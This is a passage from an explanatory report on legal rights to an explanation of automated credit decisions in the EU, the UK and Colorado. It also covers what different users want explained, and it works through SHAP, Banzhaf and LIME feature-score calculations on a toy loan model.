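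Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, and until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The attorney general has said the office will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise isn't binding and asked for at least twelve months before the duties apply.

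California's regulations on automated decisions, issued under the state's consumer privacy act, take effect on the same day. They apply only to businesses covered by that act, so they may leave out many automated systems (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a lender isn't covered, the California borrowers it rejects will still have to rely mainly on the federal notice.

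## What does the right to an explanation in Europe require?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and gives people the right to an explanation of some automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this right existed. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, confirmed it in the leading ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), and described what an explanation must contain.

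An American lender has to send Ana a notice even if she doesn't ask. Under the GDPR she has to ask, and the bank normally has a month to answer.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The dispute was about three passages. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if the decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant ask for human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision, but the article doesn't mention an explanation.

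Article 15(1)(h) gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, along with their significance and expected consequences. Only recital 71 mentions a right to obtain an explanation of the decision. Recitals are the introductory passages of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but aren't binding. Recital 71 includes the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions it covers.

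In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied a year later that no such right existed. They pointed out that only a recital explicitly mentioned a right to explanation. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to information about "the logic involved" in automated decisions, which they read as requiring a general description of how a system works. The same phrase appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what companies must tell people about the data they gather. Companies often have to provide that information before there is any decision to explain.

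The best argument on the other side starts from the right to contest a decision. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) write in *The explanation dialogues* that an explanation seems to be a prerequisite for contesting a decision. Ana can hardly argue with her rejection if she doesn't know what it was based on. They add that France and Hungary avoided the problem by writing a right to an explanation into national law.

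Some researchers in explainable AI asserted a right to an explanation before its legal status was settled. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that the GDPR added this right and gives the example of a bank rejecting a loan, though it also says that nobody yet knew how the requirement would work in practice. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) still called the existence of the right "contested".

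### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

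The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this didn't enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at its prediction. Equal weights would presumably apply to everyone the agency assessed, so she could not learn from them why her own data had led to a refusal.

The information CK received may also have been false. It included a score and suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

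The agency provided nothing further after losing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK went to court again. The Vienna Administrative Court then appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data the agency had processed, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
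- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value for a factor

CK could have used this list to recalculate her own score. The expert also wanted her to be able to check that the information was accurate, so the agency would have to give her a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

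In February 2022 the Vienna court referred a long series of questions to the Court of Justice. One was whether a person in CK's position must be told how the input variables influenced the rating. This is close to a request for feature scores, as is the third item on the expert's list. If the agency's formula just adds up the values, CK's SHAP score for a factor is her value for that factor minus the average value, as on a lender's scorecard.

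### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for the person. The judges relied partly on recital 71 and partly on the purpose of the access right, which in these cases is mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision. Supporters of the right had been making essentially the same argument.

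The company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex mathematical formula alone or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. The judgment's wording is not quite the same, but explaining the procedure seems to require this.

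Under this judgment, a company can't refuse to explain a decision because its model is complex. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the same position in 2022 but withdrew it three months after the judgment, which still binds national courts in Europe.

The judges also said, as an example, that for profiling like the agency's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt helped introduce into explainable AI after arguing that the GDPR contained no right to explanation.

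The bank could explain its model to Ana and Ben this way:

| Applicant | Change | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | stable income | approved |
| Ana | stable income | still rejected |
| Ana | clean record and guarantor | still rejected |
| Ana | stable income and clean record | approved |
| Ana | stable income and guarantor | approved |

Ana would learn from the table that a steady job alone won't get her the loan. She might not learn this from an American notice or a list of feature scores.

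A larger model has too many combinations to list, so the lender must choose which variations to mention. The judgment gives no rule for choosing them. A lender might report that a much higher income would have changed the result and leave out a smaller change to another factor that would also have changed it.

### Does the explanation have to be correct?

The words "actually applied" matter for methods such as LIME, which only approximate the model. If the agency's real calculation differed from the equal weighting it had described to CK, it had to explain the real one. The same logic would rule out a feature score that misdescribes the model. But the case didn't involve a post-hoc method, and the judges didn't say how close an approximation has to be.

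The Vienna court also worried that if CK couldn't verify what the agency told her, any company could answer such requests with something untrue. The Court of Justice dealt with only part of this problem. It said that people can verify their personal data under the general right of access, which would let Ben find out whether the bank had recorded his income correctly. It did not say that people must be able to verify the explanation itself, and it did not adopt the expert's list.

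A court or data protection authority may be able to do some of the checking. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person can see. An Austrian law generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The judges found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be balanced case by case.

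The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so the Vienna court had to decide what explanation the agency had to give CK. By then more than five years had passed since she won her first judgment.

### When does a score count as a decision?

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, a condition that looks easy to avoid. A credit agency can say that it only calculates scores and that lenders make the decisions, while a lender can say that it doesn't know how the agency calculates the scores.

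The Court of Justice closed most of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after the agency assessed her negatively. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights of the different data as a trade secret. The court ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. This is why CK could demand an explanation from the credit agency as well as complain about the phone operator.

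The SCHUFA ruling helps less when a person actually weighs up the case. Suppose a loan officer reads Ben's file, talks to him and treats the model's output as one consideration among several. The loan decision is then probably not solely automated, and the output may not have influenced it strongly enough to count as a decision itself. Two newer EU laws apply to cases like this.

### Loans since November 2026

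The EU adopted a new Consumer Credit Directive in 2023. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), member states had to pass laws to implement it by November 20, 2025 and apply them from November 20, 2026.

Article 18(8) covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. It isn't limited to "solely" automated processing, so it also protects applicants when a human decides on the loan with the help of a model. Applicants have a right to human intervention. According to the text on the legal website Lawplayer, this includes a "clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment", which should cover its logic, its risks and the effect of the automated processing on the decision. Applicants can then give the lender their own view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision.

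Like the GDPR, the directive doesn't specify what form the explanation must take. It requires lenders to explain the effect of the automated processing, which isn't the same as the effect of each feature. If the loan officer rejected Ben mainly because of the model's output, the bank could say so and then explain the model's logic in words.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for it gave individuals no right to an explanation. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* described the proposal's transparency rules for high-risk systems as "compliance-oriented", meaning that they were intended to help providers and authorities check whether a system conformed to the law. Lawmakers later added the right to an explanation as Article 86.

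According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page with the current text, a person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of what part an AI system played in a decision and what the decision mainly rested on. This right applies when a company or public body bases the decision on output from certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

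A feature score describes the model's output, but Article 86 is about the decision. If the loan officer turned Ben down because of something he said in an interview, that remark was a main element of the decision, and no scoring method applied to the model would find it. If the officer simply followed the model, the main elements might well be the features that most affected the model's output.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give people the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC reads this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR right does (*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). Article 86 may add little in consumer lending, now that the Consumer Credit Directive covers loan decisions with some human involvement. It could matter more for decisions about jobs, which no similar directive covers.

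BEUC also argues that the reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case applies to Article 86, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both protect fundamental rights. On this view, an explanation must tell people enough to recognize a possible violation of their rights, including which data the system used and how it reached the outcome. This reading is reasonable, but the Court did not interpret Article 86 in that case, and the two laws are worded differently. BEUC wants official guidelines and warns that without them the right could become a formality.

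### Has Article 86 started to apply?

Article 86 formally began to apply on August 2, 2026, the AI Act's general start date and the date that the *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from Austria's Sozialministerium had given consumers. A few days earlier, however, the EU had postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It did so largely because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late.

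The Omnibus doesn't mention Article 86. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that obligations the amendments don't address keep their old dates, which would mean the right already exists. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

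Another provision could delay the right for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the AI Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private companies have no such deadline. Read literally, this covers Article 86 too, so a bank that kept its model unchanged might never owe Ana an explanation under the AI Act. In practice banks update their credit models, and someone will have to decide whether training the same type of model on newer data is a significant change. Ana could still use the GDPR in the meantime.

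### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as national law when it left the EU, but it has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A company no longer needs to meet one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

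In return, the company must have safeguards that give people information about significant automated decisions concerning them and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules would still apply to a bank whose loan officer approves whatever the model recommends.

The new articles don't specify what this information must include, such as reasons or weights. People in Britain still have a separate right of access to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. British courts can consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling when they interpret that right, but they don't have to follow the ruling because it came after Brexit.

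### Do feature scores satisfy these laws?

None of the laws mentions feature scores, and each describes the explanation in different terms.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the company must explain | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated, with significant effects | Procedure and principles actually applied | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | The assessment, including its logic and risks | November 20, 2026 |
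| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on output from certain high-risk systems | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | August 2, 2026, but unclear before December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant, without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | February 2026 |

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which explanation methods come closest to meeting such duties. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, they rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, then decided which properties each part of the AI Act requires. For Article 86 they considered four mandatory: an explanation should include only features that influenced the output, leave out none that did, stay similar for similar cases, and be short. They treated a fifth, resistance to deliberate manipulation, as partly required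 and gave it half weight.

To get a method's overall score, Sovrano and colleagues divided its ratings by five, averaged them within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) and then averaged the groups. SHAP got 5 on both faithfulness properties, 4 on both robustness properties and 3 for brevity, so its group scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Its overall score is 0.80, the highest of the ten methods. The paper lists only the top three methods for Article 86, so the results for DiCE and LIME in the table below come from applying the same formula to the paper's ratings.

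| Method | Type of explanation | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | feature scores | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | rules | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | feature scores | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

LIME, which also produces feature scores, falls much further behind SHAP than DiCE does, so SHAP's lead doesn't show that feature scores are better in general. That lead also depends heavily on SHAP's perfect marks for faithfulness, which Sovrano and colleagues give only for exact values. Lenders with large models often have to use approximations, and other researchers dispute whether even exact values describe a model correctly.

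The ratings are also matters of judgement. ChatGPT drafted them from the researchers' guidelines, and the researchers changed every score after reviewing the literature. Varying the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't change the ranking, but that doesn't test the ratings. The researchers warn that a high score is not proof of compliance, and Article 86 doesn't list the properties they rated. The Court of Justice suggested that telling people what would have changed the result could be enough under the GDPR. If the researchers had also rated the methods on this, DiCE would presumably have done better than SHAP.

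State and colleagues asked legal experts who worked on AI and law to judge explanations as if they were a bank's legal consultants. The imaginary bank used a model, trained on German credit data, that approved a loan if the applicant's predicted risk was below 0.5. The explanations came from SHAP, from DiCE and from LORE, a method that gives one rule for the actual decision and another for how it could have been different. Nine experts completed the questionnaire, and six took part in interviews afterwards.

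The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. They had mixed views on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR, and State and colleagues couldn't say that any of the methods complied. The experts seemed to find an explanation more acceptable the better it helped people exercise their rights. This fits the reasoning of the Court of Justice, which tied the explanation to the right to contest a decision. Whether an explanation helps people win a challenge is a separate question.

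Nine experts are too few to rank the methods. They also judged the explanations roughly as the software produced them, and a bank could present the same content more clearly. But if specialists in AI law struggled with these explanations, an ordinary bank customer probably would too. The GDPR requires explanations that the customer can understand.

The Vienna court's question about the influence of each input was the closest any of these laws came to requiring feature scores, but the Court of Justice did not require them in its answer. A lender may still find scores useful for deciding which features to mention, and a lawful explanation could include a short, accurate ranking. To give the kind of explanation the Court used as an example, the bank would have to change Ana's data, run the model again and tell her what happened, which it can do without calculating any scores.

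## What do users want explained?

Laws on explanation mostly protect the person a decision is about, but other people also need to understand a bank's model, for different purposes. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, mentions developers who check a model's data and structure, experts who check predictions against their knowledge of the field, and affected people who want to know why something happened or what could change it. Auditors, who examine models for a bank or its regulator, have different questions.

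| Who asks | Typical question about the bank's model | What the answer is for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does it get these applicants wrong? | Fixing the data or the model |
| Loan officer | Why did it reject Ben, and does that make sense? | Following or overruling the model |
| Auditor | Does it behave sensibly for all kinds of applicants? | Approving the model or demanding changes |
| Applicant | Why was I rejected, and what should I change? | Correcting an error, contesting the decision or applying again |

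### Developers and auditors

In the early years of explainable AI, explanations mostly went to the people who built the models. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation methods, and the rest described how organisations had used them. Feature scores were the most common method, and most of these were Shapley values. Of the eight uses the paper lists, five served engineers, three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts or content moderators, and none served the people whose cases the model had judged.

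The data scientists wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. One suspected that a model with 60 features might do just as well with five. Others worried that new data would drift away from the training data, and wanted to know whether the drifting features mattered.

Feature scores suit this kind of work because they can reveal that a model relies on the wrong features. One company built a detector for raised cheeks and found that it relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. Developers can also check a suspicion by retraining the model on changed data, so a misleading score would harm them less than it would harm Ana.

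Auditors need evidence about many cases. Financial companies told Bhatt and colleagues that every model had to pass an internal audit before use. Auditors wanted to see whether the model's reasoning was sound and whether small changes to the inputs caused unexpectedly large changes in the output. Feature scores can help with the first question, for example by showing that a model relies heavily on a feature it shouldn't use. An auditor has to change the inputs and run the model again to answer the second question.

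One company in the study explained credit-risk models for financial institutions. Risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values before a model went into use, to check that it relied on the same features a person would. Loan officers could also see the values, and the company hoped to show them to applicants eventually. It imagined telling a customer something like "55% of the decision was decided by your age", which might explain the decision but wouldn't give the customer anything they could change.

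Organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to the people affected. The explanations often clashed with what experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidence in the data. Some methods were too slow, and some risked revealing private information. An insurer wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but a few unusual customers influenced everyone's premiums, so the method kept selecting them.

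Explanation methods have since become common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms, three-quarters of which used AI. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method, most often general rankings of features (72%) and Shapley-based scores (64%). These figures cover uses from fraud detection to customer service and don't show who sees the explanations, so they can't confirm or refute the finding that engineers benefit most.

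### Loan officers and clinicians

A professional who receives a prediction has to decide whether to act on it. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who seemed generally well but whom a model had classified as high-risk.

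The clinicians wanted to know which features led to the prediction, so they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and what it had left out, such as part of a patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it was less accurate.

Clinicians also wanted explanations they could act on. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that highlighting a patient's age is useless if the clinician would do the same thing at any age, even if age strongly affects the model's prediction. Seeing similar past patients could help with a diagnosis, but in an emergency neither these cases nor counterfactual explanations were worth the extra reading. A loan officer with a day to decide might want both kinds of explanation.

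Ten clinicians at one hospital are a small sample, and most of them already knew a fair amount about machine learning. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, covered a wider range of products, but they interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM instead of users. The interviews were mostly about tools that support analysis or decisions. The researchers prepared a list of questions that existing explanation methods could address, plus some about a model's data, output and performance, and asked the interviewees which of these came up in practice.

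The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the prepared categories covered 124 of them. Many of the others had nothing to do with explaining AI, but some revealed gaps in the categories, such as how the system changes over time and what happened to other people who used it. Users of every product asked why the system had given a particular result, especially when they had expected a different one. Users asked what would change the result only three times. This may be partly because few of the products had a feature for showing this, as the designers could easily think of uses for one.

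The clinicians in one study liked the idea of a confidence score, but the designers in the other repeatedly dismissed such scores because users couldn't tell what to do with them. The designers also ranked questions about accuracy near the bottom, which surprised Liao and colleagues. Still, both groups thought users should know where a system is likely to fail. A loan officer would probably learn more from "this model is often wrong about self-employed applicants" than from "this model is 87% accurate".

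Professionals may also want to know things about the world that they can't learn from a feature score. For example, one designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. A manager can do nothing about a delay caused by weather, but might fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call.

Paterakis and colleagues described much the same difficulty in 2025. Engineers provide a ranked list of features and believe they have explained the model. The recipients then ask how the prediction would change if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data in all conditions. This account is based on the researchers' experience, not a count of cases, but it suggests that better software has not solved the problem.

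### Applicants

People strongly support a right to an explanation when a bank turns down a loan. Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, surveyed 62 members of the public and 37 bank employees. Of the public, 98.4% thought a customer in this position is entitled to an explanation, and 65.6% said a legal right to one was very important. Of the employees, 86.5% thought the right should be mandatory when the decision is automated.

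Lui and colleagues recruited the public by email and social media, without specifically seeking rejected applicants, and the employees came from only two banks. It is also easy to agree in a survey that customers deserve an explanation. The answers show that respondents favour the right in principle, but not how many would ask for an explanation or use it.

The public had clear views about the content:

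| What an explanation should include | Share of the public who chose it |
|---|---|
| Full list of the criteria used | 83.3% |
| The bank's concerns about the application | 81.7% |
| Who decided | 53.3% |
| The role of AI in the decision | 43.3% |

A list of criteria could be the same for every applicant, so it would not explain why the bank had rejected Ana in particular. The bank's concerns would explain this, and they are also closer to what feature scores provide. But the bank employees liked this option least.

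Lui and colleagues conclude that people also want to know how to improve their creditworthiness, which is plausible, but their reported results offer little direct support for it. One respondent suggested advice on how to get approved next time, which doesn't seem to have been among the options. The legal experts State and colleagues consulted about rejected loans offer only slightly more support. They preferred explanations of the individual decision to explanations of the whole model, and one praised counterfactuals as something a customer could act on. The experts' answers were much the same whether the model had been right or wrong about the applicant, so they apparently didn't think that only mistakes need explaining.

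Some people want to know what a system could take into account. A participant in *Information That Matters* (2024), a study about people affected by algorithmic decisions, asked whether a system that classifies people could also use their IQ. Feature scores don't help here because they cover only the features a model already has.

The explanations people ask for may not be the ones that help them most. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues found in *Credit where credit is due* (2025) that people who saw more of an algorithm's workings felt more confident but were, on average, worse at judging its credit decisions.

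### Which questions can a feature score answer?

Liao and colleagues matched each type of explanation to the questions it can address, and matched local feature scores only to "why" questions. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi reach a similar conclusion in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), using a model that scores requests for a higher credit limit. For a sample applicant, Alex, who gets a score of 31, SHAP scores show which features mattered most and whether each one helped or hurt. They don't show whether a higher value of some feature would raise the result, or what Alex could change to reach 50. Five of the nine laypeople interviewed still tried to work out one or both from the SHAP scores.

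Ana could ask the bank several questions of this kind.

| Ana's question | Can a feature score answer it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| Why was I rejected? | Yes, in part | The model's rule |
| Why me and not my neighbour? | Yes, if the neighbour is the comparison | A list of the differences that mattered |
| What if I had a stable income? | Usually not | Running the model again |
| What should I change? | No | A counterfactual explanation |
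| When does the model fail? | No | Tests on many applicants |

SHAP would count all three missing features against Ana, with income counting the most. This is a reasonable answer to "why was I rejected?", but it would mislead her about what to change, because a stable income has the largest score but isn't enough by itself. She also needs to know which changes she can make. Finding a guarantor might take a week, while clearing a payment record could take years, and the scores don't reflect this difference.

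A responsibility score comes closer, because it accounts for other necessary changes. Ben's income would get the highest possible score. Each of Ana's three features needs one other change, so all three would get the same, lower score, and she still couldn't tell which pairs of changes work.

Feature scores can answer the question about the neighbour fairly easily. Suppose the neighbour has a stable income and a guarantor but, like Ana, no clean record. If the bank uses the neighbour as the whole reference population, SHAP divides the difference between the neighbour's approval (1) and Ana's rejection (0) among the features. Income and the guarantor each get −0.5, because the neighbour would have been rejected if either had been missing. The payment record gets zero because the two applicants don't differ on it. Liao and colleagues note that the difficulty is often in knowing which comparison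 the person has in mind. The bank would have to ask Ana whom she is comparing herself with.

A SHAP score concerns the value the applicant has, so it doesn't directly answer "what if" questions about a different value. In a linear model she could work out the answer from the coefficients, but the bank's model has none. Scores based on gradients measure the effect of a very small change, so they are little use for a yes-or-no feature such as having a guarantor.

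To find out when the model fails, the bank needs to compare its predictions with what happened later. An odd explanation score can give a developer a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The comparison is hard even with good records, because the bank can count the approved applicants who didn't repay but can't directly observe whether Ben would have repaid a loan he never received.

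## How are feature scores computed?

The bank could score Ana's three features in several ways, each giving different numbers. SHAP and LIME both use the model's outputs for altered versions of her application, but they combine those outputs differently. Responsibility scores count the changes that would get her the loan. Gradient methods measure how much very small changes in the inputs affect the model's output.

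### The Shapley formula

Shapley's formula divides joint earnings by considering every order in which the players could arrive one at a time. In each order, a player receives whatever their arrival adds to the earnings. The player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all possible orders.

In symbols, let n be the number of players and v(S) the amount that a group S earns without the others. The Shapley value of player i is

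φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include player i, and |S| is the size of the group. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, this share is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 if S contains one of them. The second bracket is what player i adds to the group.

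The properties that only this formula has are called axioms. In the form that Sarpong and Commey use, there are four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are combined into one, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

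The proof starts from simple games in which a team earns 1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Under the dummy axiom, outsiders get nothing, and under symmetry and efficiency, the team members must split the 1 equally. Every other game is a sum of multiples of these simple games, so additivity determines the shares in all of them.

### From players to features

In SHAP, the players are the applicant's features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are fixed at the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the reference population. This is the average output when S is empty and the applicant's own output when S contains every feature. By the efficiency property, the scores therefore add up to the applicant's output minus the average output.

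A bank can let the other features vary in two ways. It can fill them in from any case in the reference population, which gives the "interventional" version of SHAP. Or it can use only cases that match the applicant on the features in S, which gives the "conditional" version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version, then simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which leads to the interventional version.

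The two versions agree if the features are independent. The bank's features are independent because all eight combinations are equally common. Among real applicants, people with stable incomes probably have clean payment records more often than others, so the two versions would give different scores. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley scores say which version they used.

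Lundberg and Lee replaced Shapley's axioms with three properties suited to models. Local accuracy requires the scores and the average output to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the case. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present. For a given value function v, only the Shapley formula satisfies all three properties, but they don't determine which v to use.

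### Ana's SHAP scores

Ana has no stable income, no clean record and no guarantor. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the bank's average output is 3/8 and its output for Ana is 0. To compute her feature scores, the bank needs the average output with each possible set of features fixed at her values.

| Features fixed at Ana's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| Income | 0 |
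| Record | 1/4 |
| Guarantor | 1/4 |
| Any two, or all three | 0 |

For example, holding only the record fixed gives 1/4 because, of the four kinds of applicant without a clean record, the model approves only the kind with both a stable income and a guarantor.

The bank can then fix her features one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and note how much the average output changes at each step.

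| Order | Income | Record | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, record, guarantor | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, guarantor, record | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Record, income, guarantor | −2/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| Record, guarantor, income | 0 | −1/8 | −2/8 |
| Guarantor, income, record | −2/8 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Guarantor, record, income | 0 | −2/8 | −1/8 |
| **Average (SHAP score)** | **−5/24** | **−2/24** | **−2/24** |

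The scores add up to −9/24, or −3/8, which is the difference between Ana's output and the average. All three features count against her, and her income accounts for more than half of the total.

Her record gets a negative score even though a clean record alone would not have helped her. The score comes entirely from orders in which the bank fixes the value of her record before that of her income. At that point the calculation still allows for a stable income, in which case her record could matter.

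Shapley scores average over orders so that they add up to the total to be explained, a property called efficiency. The Banzhaf index, a related score Bertossi describes, averages a player's contributions over all groups of other players, weighting each group equally. It would give Ana −7/32 for income and −3/32 for each of the other features. These add up to −13/32, while the total to be explained is −12/32. The ranking is the same, so a bank that only wants to list reasons in order would gain little here from the Shapley weights.

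### Why SHAP matches the lenders' rule on a scorecard

On a scorecard, an applicant's total is the sum of the points for each factor. Suppose a lender fixes one more factor at the applicant's value and fills in the rest from the reference population. The expected total changes by the applicant's points for that factor minus the average points for it. Since the factors don't interact, the change is the same whichever factors the lender has already fixed, and averaging over orders leaves it as it is:

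SHAP score = applicant's points − average points

This has the opposite sign to the shortfall that US lenders may use to pick the reasons in their notices, but is otherwise the same. In the earlier scorecard example, comparing the applicant who has 65 points with all applicants gives SHAP scores of −25 for income, −23 for payment record and −1 for account age. They add up to −49, which is her total minus the average of 114.

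Lundberg and Lee derive the same kind of result for linear models by assuming independent features. The interventional version doesn't need that assumption on a scorecard, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but the conditional version does. If people with low incomes also tend to have bad payment records, fixing a low income also lowers the expected points for the payment record, and the income score includes part of that change.

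The equivalence also depends on explaining the total rather than the decision. The decision is yes or no, based on whether the applicant reaches the pass mark of 105, so whether extra points for one factor change it depends on the other factors. If the lender applied SHAP to the decision, the scores would generally not match the shortfalls.

### Fitting a simple model with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues describe the following procedure for LIME when its simple model is a linear one:

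1. Make many altered versions of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text.
2. Run the black-box model on each version.
3. Give each version a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Choose a limited number of features and fit a linear model to the outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted versions count most.

The coefficients of the linear model are the feature scores. The person using LIME decides how many features to keep. With three features, the bank can keep them all and use all eight combinations instead of a random sample.

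If the bank weights the eight combinations equally, the fitted model is

output ≈ −1/4 + 3/4 × income + 1/4 × record + 1/4 × guarantor

where each feature is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The coefficients are positive because they describe the effect of having something that Ana lacks. Each one is a difference between two averages. The model approves three in four applicants with a stable income and none without, so income gets 3/4. It approves two in four with a clean record and one in four without, so the record gets 1/4.

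The fitted model isn't very accurate. It predicts −1/4 for Ana, whose real output is 0, and 1/2 for someone with only a stable income, whom the bank would also reject. No linear model can reproduce the bank's rule, because the effect of a guarantor depends on the other two features. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that users can measure how well the linear model fits the sampled versions.

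Equal weights also make the explanation global, so Ana, Ben and everyone else would get the same three coefficients. Weighting cases by their closeness to Ana's makes the explanation specific to her. LIME's usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original case and the user chooses σ. For yes-or-no features, D² can be the number of changed features, so each change multiplies the weight by the same factor.

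| Effect of each change on the weight | Income | Record | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cuts it to a half | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
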